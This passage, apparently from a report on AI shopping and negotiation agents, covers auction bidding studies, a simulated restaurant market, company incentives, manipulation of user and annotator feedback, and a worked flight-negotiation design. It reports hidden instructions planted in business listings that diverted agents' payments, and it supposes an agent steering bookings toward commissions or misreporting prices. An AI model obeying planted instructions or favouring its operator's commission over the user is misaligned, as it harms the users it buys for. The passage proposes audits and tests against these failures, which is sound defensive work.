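People in such experiments tend to bid too much, but the models bid too little. This may be because the most common plan they wrote before bidding was to bid just under the item's value to keep a profit, which makes sense when winners pay their own bid but not when they pay the second-highest. The rising-price auction, which is obviously strategy-proof, corrected most of this error. The models did not see when their rivals dropped out, so they cannot have improved by copying their rivals.

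Some wording changes also improved sealed bids. When the researchers explained that a bid decides whether the bidder wins but not what they pay, the average size of the error fell from $3.20 to $1.95. Asking the models to think about what the other bidders would do raised it from $3.16 to $3.93. None of the 600 plans the models wrote after the helpful explanation repeated its main point, even though their bids improved. A designer should therefore judge an agent by its bids rather than by how well it describes the auction.

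More recent models hardly need this help. Across GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average error with sealed bids was three cents. But Claude Sonnet 5's error rose from zero to $8.70 when Zhu and colleagues kept the auction the same but told bidders that the other bids set a "price to win". In many of these cases, the model correctly derived the best strategy for a different auction, in which winners pay their own bid. With three bidders, that strategy is to bid two-thirds of the item's value.

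Bidding this low can lose the user an item that an honest bid would have won at a good price. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini bid correctly under both descriptions. Before an agent bids with real money, its maker should test it on several descriptions of the same rules, using known values, and check that the bids do not change.

### Finding and comparing offers

An agent that knows its user's wishes and keeps them private can still buy the wrong thing. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which agents for customers dealt with agents for businesses. In the larger version, 100 customers looked for meals among 300 restaurants. Each wanted certain dishes and amenities, such as outdoor seating, and a meal that lacked any of them was worth nothing to that customer. If $V$ is the value of the right meal and $P$ is its price, the customer's gain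 is

$$U = V \times F - P,$$

where $F$ is 1 if the meal meets every requirement and 0 if it does not.

The customer's agent knew all the requirements and had instructions to find the cheapest meal that met them, so any losses arose after elicitation. When the market showed each agent the three businesses that matched best, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. They did worse when they had to write their own searches. As the list of results grew from three businesses to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw.

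The agents also tended to buy from whoever answered first. Depending on the model and the market, they accepted the first proposal 60–100% of the time and almost never the third. In such a market, a restaurant would gain more by replying faster than by improving its food or lowering its prices. Learning what an hour is worth to the user would not help a flight agent that behaved this way, because it would never compare the direct flight with the one that had a stopover.

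Bansal and colleagues also had businesses add false awards, invented reviews or hidden instructions to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tricks, while hidden instructions often diverted every payment made by GPT-4o and two smaller open models. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well resist more tricks and compare offers better. Designers don't have to rely on such improvements, because ordinary software can wait for a fixed time, collect the offers, reject those that break a requirement and calculate which of the rest is best. The log should show how many offers had arrived when the agent chose.

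### The company behind the agent

The company that runs an agent decides which model negotiates, and users may not be able to tell whether it chose well. Anthropic ran four copies of its employee market and, in two of them, secretly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 at random. For the same item, Opus got sellers $2.68 more than Haiku on average and saved buyers $2.45. The median price was $12.

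The employees did not notice. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. A company could therefore move its users to a cheaper model without them realising that they were paying more for their purchases.

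The size of this disadvantage varies. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes retail negotiations in which buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more. In Imas and colleagues' car experiment, better models made little difference, perhaps because participants could make up for a weaker model by rehearsing and revising their strategies.

The agents in all of these tests had only one side to serve, but a commercial agent may have more than one. Suppose a company earns a 5% commission on each ticket. It makes $6 more when its agent books a direct flight that costs $120 extra, even if the user values an hour at $9 and would be $12 worse off. Users could not easily detect this from their own bookings, because the agent could always say that they had seemed to be in a hurry. An auditor could give the agent the same user and the same two flights many times, changing only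 which flight pays the commission. If the bookings change with the commission, the agent is not serving the user alone.

The notes a company stores about a user raise a similar problem. Keeping them on the user's own computer, as Shaikh and colleagues' screenshot-based assistant does, doesn't make them private if the models that read them run elsewhere. A user therefore needs to know where the agent stores and processes its notes, who can buy or request them, and whether the company trains other models on them.

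Users can check some of this themselves. They could tell the agent that they never fly before 10 a.m., delete the agent's note of this, and ask for a flight in a new conversation. If the agent still avoids early departures, it has kept the information somewhere else. Checking whether the company passes data to sellers takes more work. An auditor could open pairs of accounts that differ only in the price limit they give the agent, then compare the fares airlines later offer them. If accounts with high limits consistently get higher fares, the information has probably reached the airlines.

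### When many users shape one model

Even a user with no reason to mislead their own agent may have a reason to exaggerate their feedback if the company uses it to train a model for everyone. For example, a company might ask three users to rate two default rules for new customers from 1 to 10, and adopt the rule with the higher total.

| | Book the cheapest flight | Book the fastest flight |
|---|---|---|
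| First user | 6 | 5 |
| Second user | 6 | 5 |
| Third user | 4 | 7 |
| Total if all are honest | 16 | 17 |
| Total if only the first user exaggerates (10 and 1) | 20 | 13 |
| Total if all exaggerate | 21 | 12 |

The fastest flight wins if everyone is honest, because the third user cares more about the difference than the other two do. The first user can make the cheapest flight win by rating it 10 and the fastest 1. Once everyone exaggerates like this, the ratings show only that two of the three users prefer the cheapest flight, and the company can no longer tell how much each user cares.

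The company could ask which of the two rules each person prefers and count votes. No one can then gain by lying, but the count ignores how strongly people feel. With three or more rules to choose from, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that some voters can sometimes gain by lying. The company can avoid most of the conflict by letting each user's feedback affect only that user's agent. A user might still exaggerate to teach the agent faster, as the music listeners did, but not to outvote other people.

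In a service with millions of users, one person's ratings barely affect the model, so few people have much reason to manipulate them. Organised groups, such as hotels that pay people to praise an agent whenever it recommends them, are a greater risk. Another problem is that ordinary users have little reason to think before they click.

Carelessness also matters when companies pay people to judge a model's answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, these annotators compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. The developer often cannot check a judgement directly, so it might instead pay annotators for agreeing with each other.

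Suppose reading two answers properly takes effort worth 20 cents to an annotator and lets them identify the better one nine times in ten. The developer pays two annotators $1 each whenever they agree. If both read, they agree 82% of the time and each earns an average of 62 cents after subtracting the effort. If one reads and the other always picks the first answer, they agree half the time, so the one who doesn't read earns an average of 50 cents and would do better to read. But if both always pick the first answer, they agree every time and each earns $1 without reading anything. Both reading and both picking the first answer are equilibria, but the annotators earn more when neither reads.

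Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, treat annotators' effort and honesty as parts of one problem. One of their conditions for a good payment scheme is that uninformed answers should not form an equilibrium. They propose Acyclic Peer Agreement, which they hope to prove meets this condition and two others. Until someone proves that such a scheme works, a developer can include some pairs of answers where it already knows which is better, and repeat some pairs with the order reversed. An annotator who always picks the first answer will contradict themselves on every reversed pair.

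### A flight agent that negotiates

Suppose the airline now has its own sales agent, which asks $120 extra for the direct flight but may accept less. The direct flight again saves 12 hours, and the user values an hour at $15, so they would pay up to $180. The user's agent doesn't know this.

The agent starts with the user's records, where it can find the home airport, calendar dates and usual luggage. It treats past choices between time and money only as a first guess, since an employer may have set the budget. It then asks what the trip is for, and the user says it's for a wedding. Next it asks, "Would you pay $120 more to arrive 12 hours sooner?" The user says yes.

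The agent does not ask for the user's maximum. It didn't need the maximum when the price was fixed, and in a negotiation it might reveal that number to the airline. If the airline learned that the user would pay up to $180, it could charge $179. If it learns only that the user has agreed to $120, it can refuse to go below $120, and the user loses no more than a possible discount.

The agent then opens with an offer of $60, because rival airlines charge about that much extra for similar direct flights. It would have made the same offer whatever the user had answered. It does not claim that $60 is the user's limit or that another buyer is waiting. It also asks the rival airlines for offers and sets a deadline for replies, so that it doesn't take the first offer to arrive. The sales agent replies that it will come down to $95. The user's agent shows the user this reply in full, with the baggage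 and cancellation terms, and buys the ticket after the user approves it.

If cheap seats ran out and the price rose to $150, the agent would need another answer to be sure the user would accept it. Suppose the agent originally considered every value from $0 to $30 an hour equally likely, so the user's limit could be anywhere from $0 to $360. After the "yes" to $120, the limit must lie between $120 and $360. Buying at $150 without asking would gain the user $90 on average, and asking first would raise this to $91.88. Under the value-of-information rule, the extra $1.88 may not justify interrupting the user.

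The agent should ask anyway, because the user agreed to $120 and not to $150. The calculation depends on the agent's guess about how much people value their time, which the user cannot check. If the agent could exceed its instructions whenever its estimates looked favourable, the user's answer would be meaningless. The agent should also pause for approval before every purchase, whatever the price, because if it paused only above $120, the airline could learn that limit from the delay.

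Afterwards, the agent keeps a short note on the user's device: "Agreed to pay $120 to save 12 hours, for a wedding." It does not infer that the user generally prefers direct flights. The airline will keep its own record of the negotiation, which the agent cannot delete and which may affect the user's next fare. The agent can at least compare that fare with the one the airline shows to customers who have not identified themselves.

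| Step | Possible failure | Log entry or test that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Read records for facts about the trip | The agent mistakes an employer's budget for the user's taste | Each inference in the log names the bookings behind it; the user can mark them as work trips |
| Ask about the purpose, then about the price on offer | The question cannot change the booking, or the user answers without reading | The log gives the best flight after each possible answer; the agent asks again later with the framing reversed |
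| Make offers based on public fares | The offers reveal the user's limit | Repeated negotiations in which only the limit differs |
| Describe the user's position to the airline | The agent invents a deadline, a rival buyer or a fixed demand | A comparison of each claim to the airline with the user's own words |
| Collect offers until a deadline | The agent accepts the first one | Arrival times of all offers and the time of the choice; a test in which the best offer arrives last |
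| Ask the user to approve the purchase | The agent misreports the price or terms | An automatic comparison of the figures shown to the user with the airline's last message |
| Keep a dated note with its context | The agent applies a wedding answer to a routine trip | The log lists which notes affected each booking |

The agent should protect the log as carefully as the notes because it contains the user's answers alongside every offer. An airline that obtained it could see that the user had agreed to $120 before the price fell to $95. The agent should store the log where the user can read it but the airline cannot, and delete the negotiation details once the user has taken the flight and no dispute remains.
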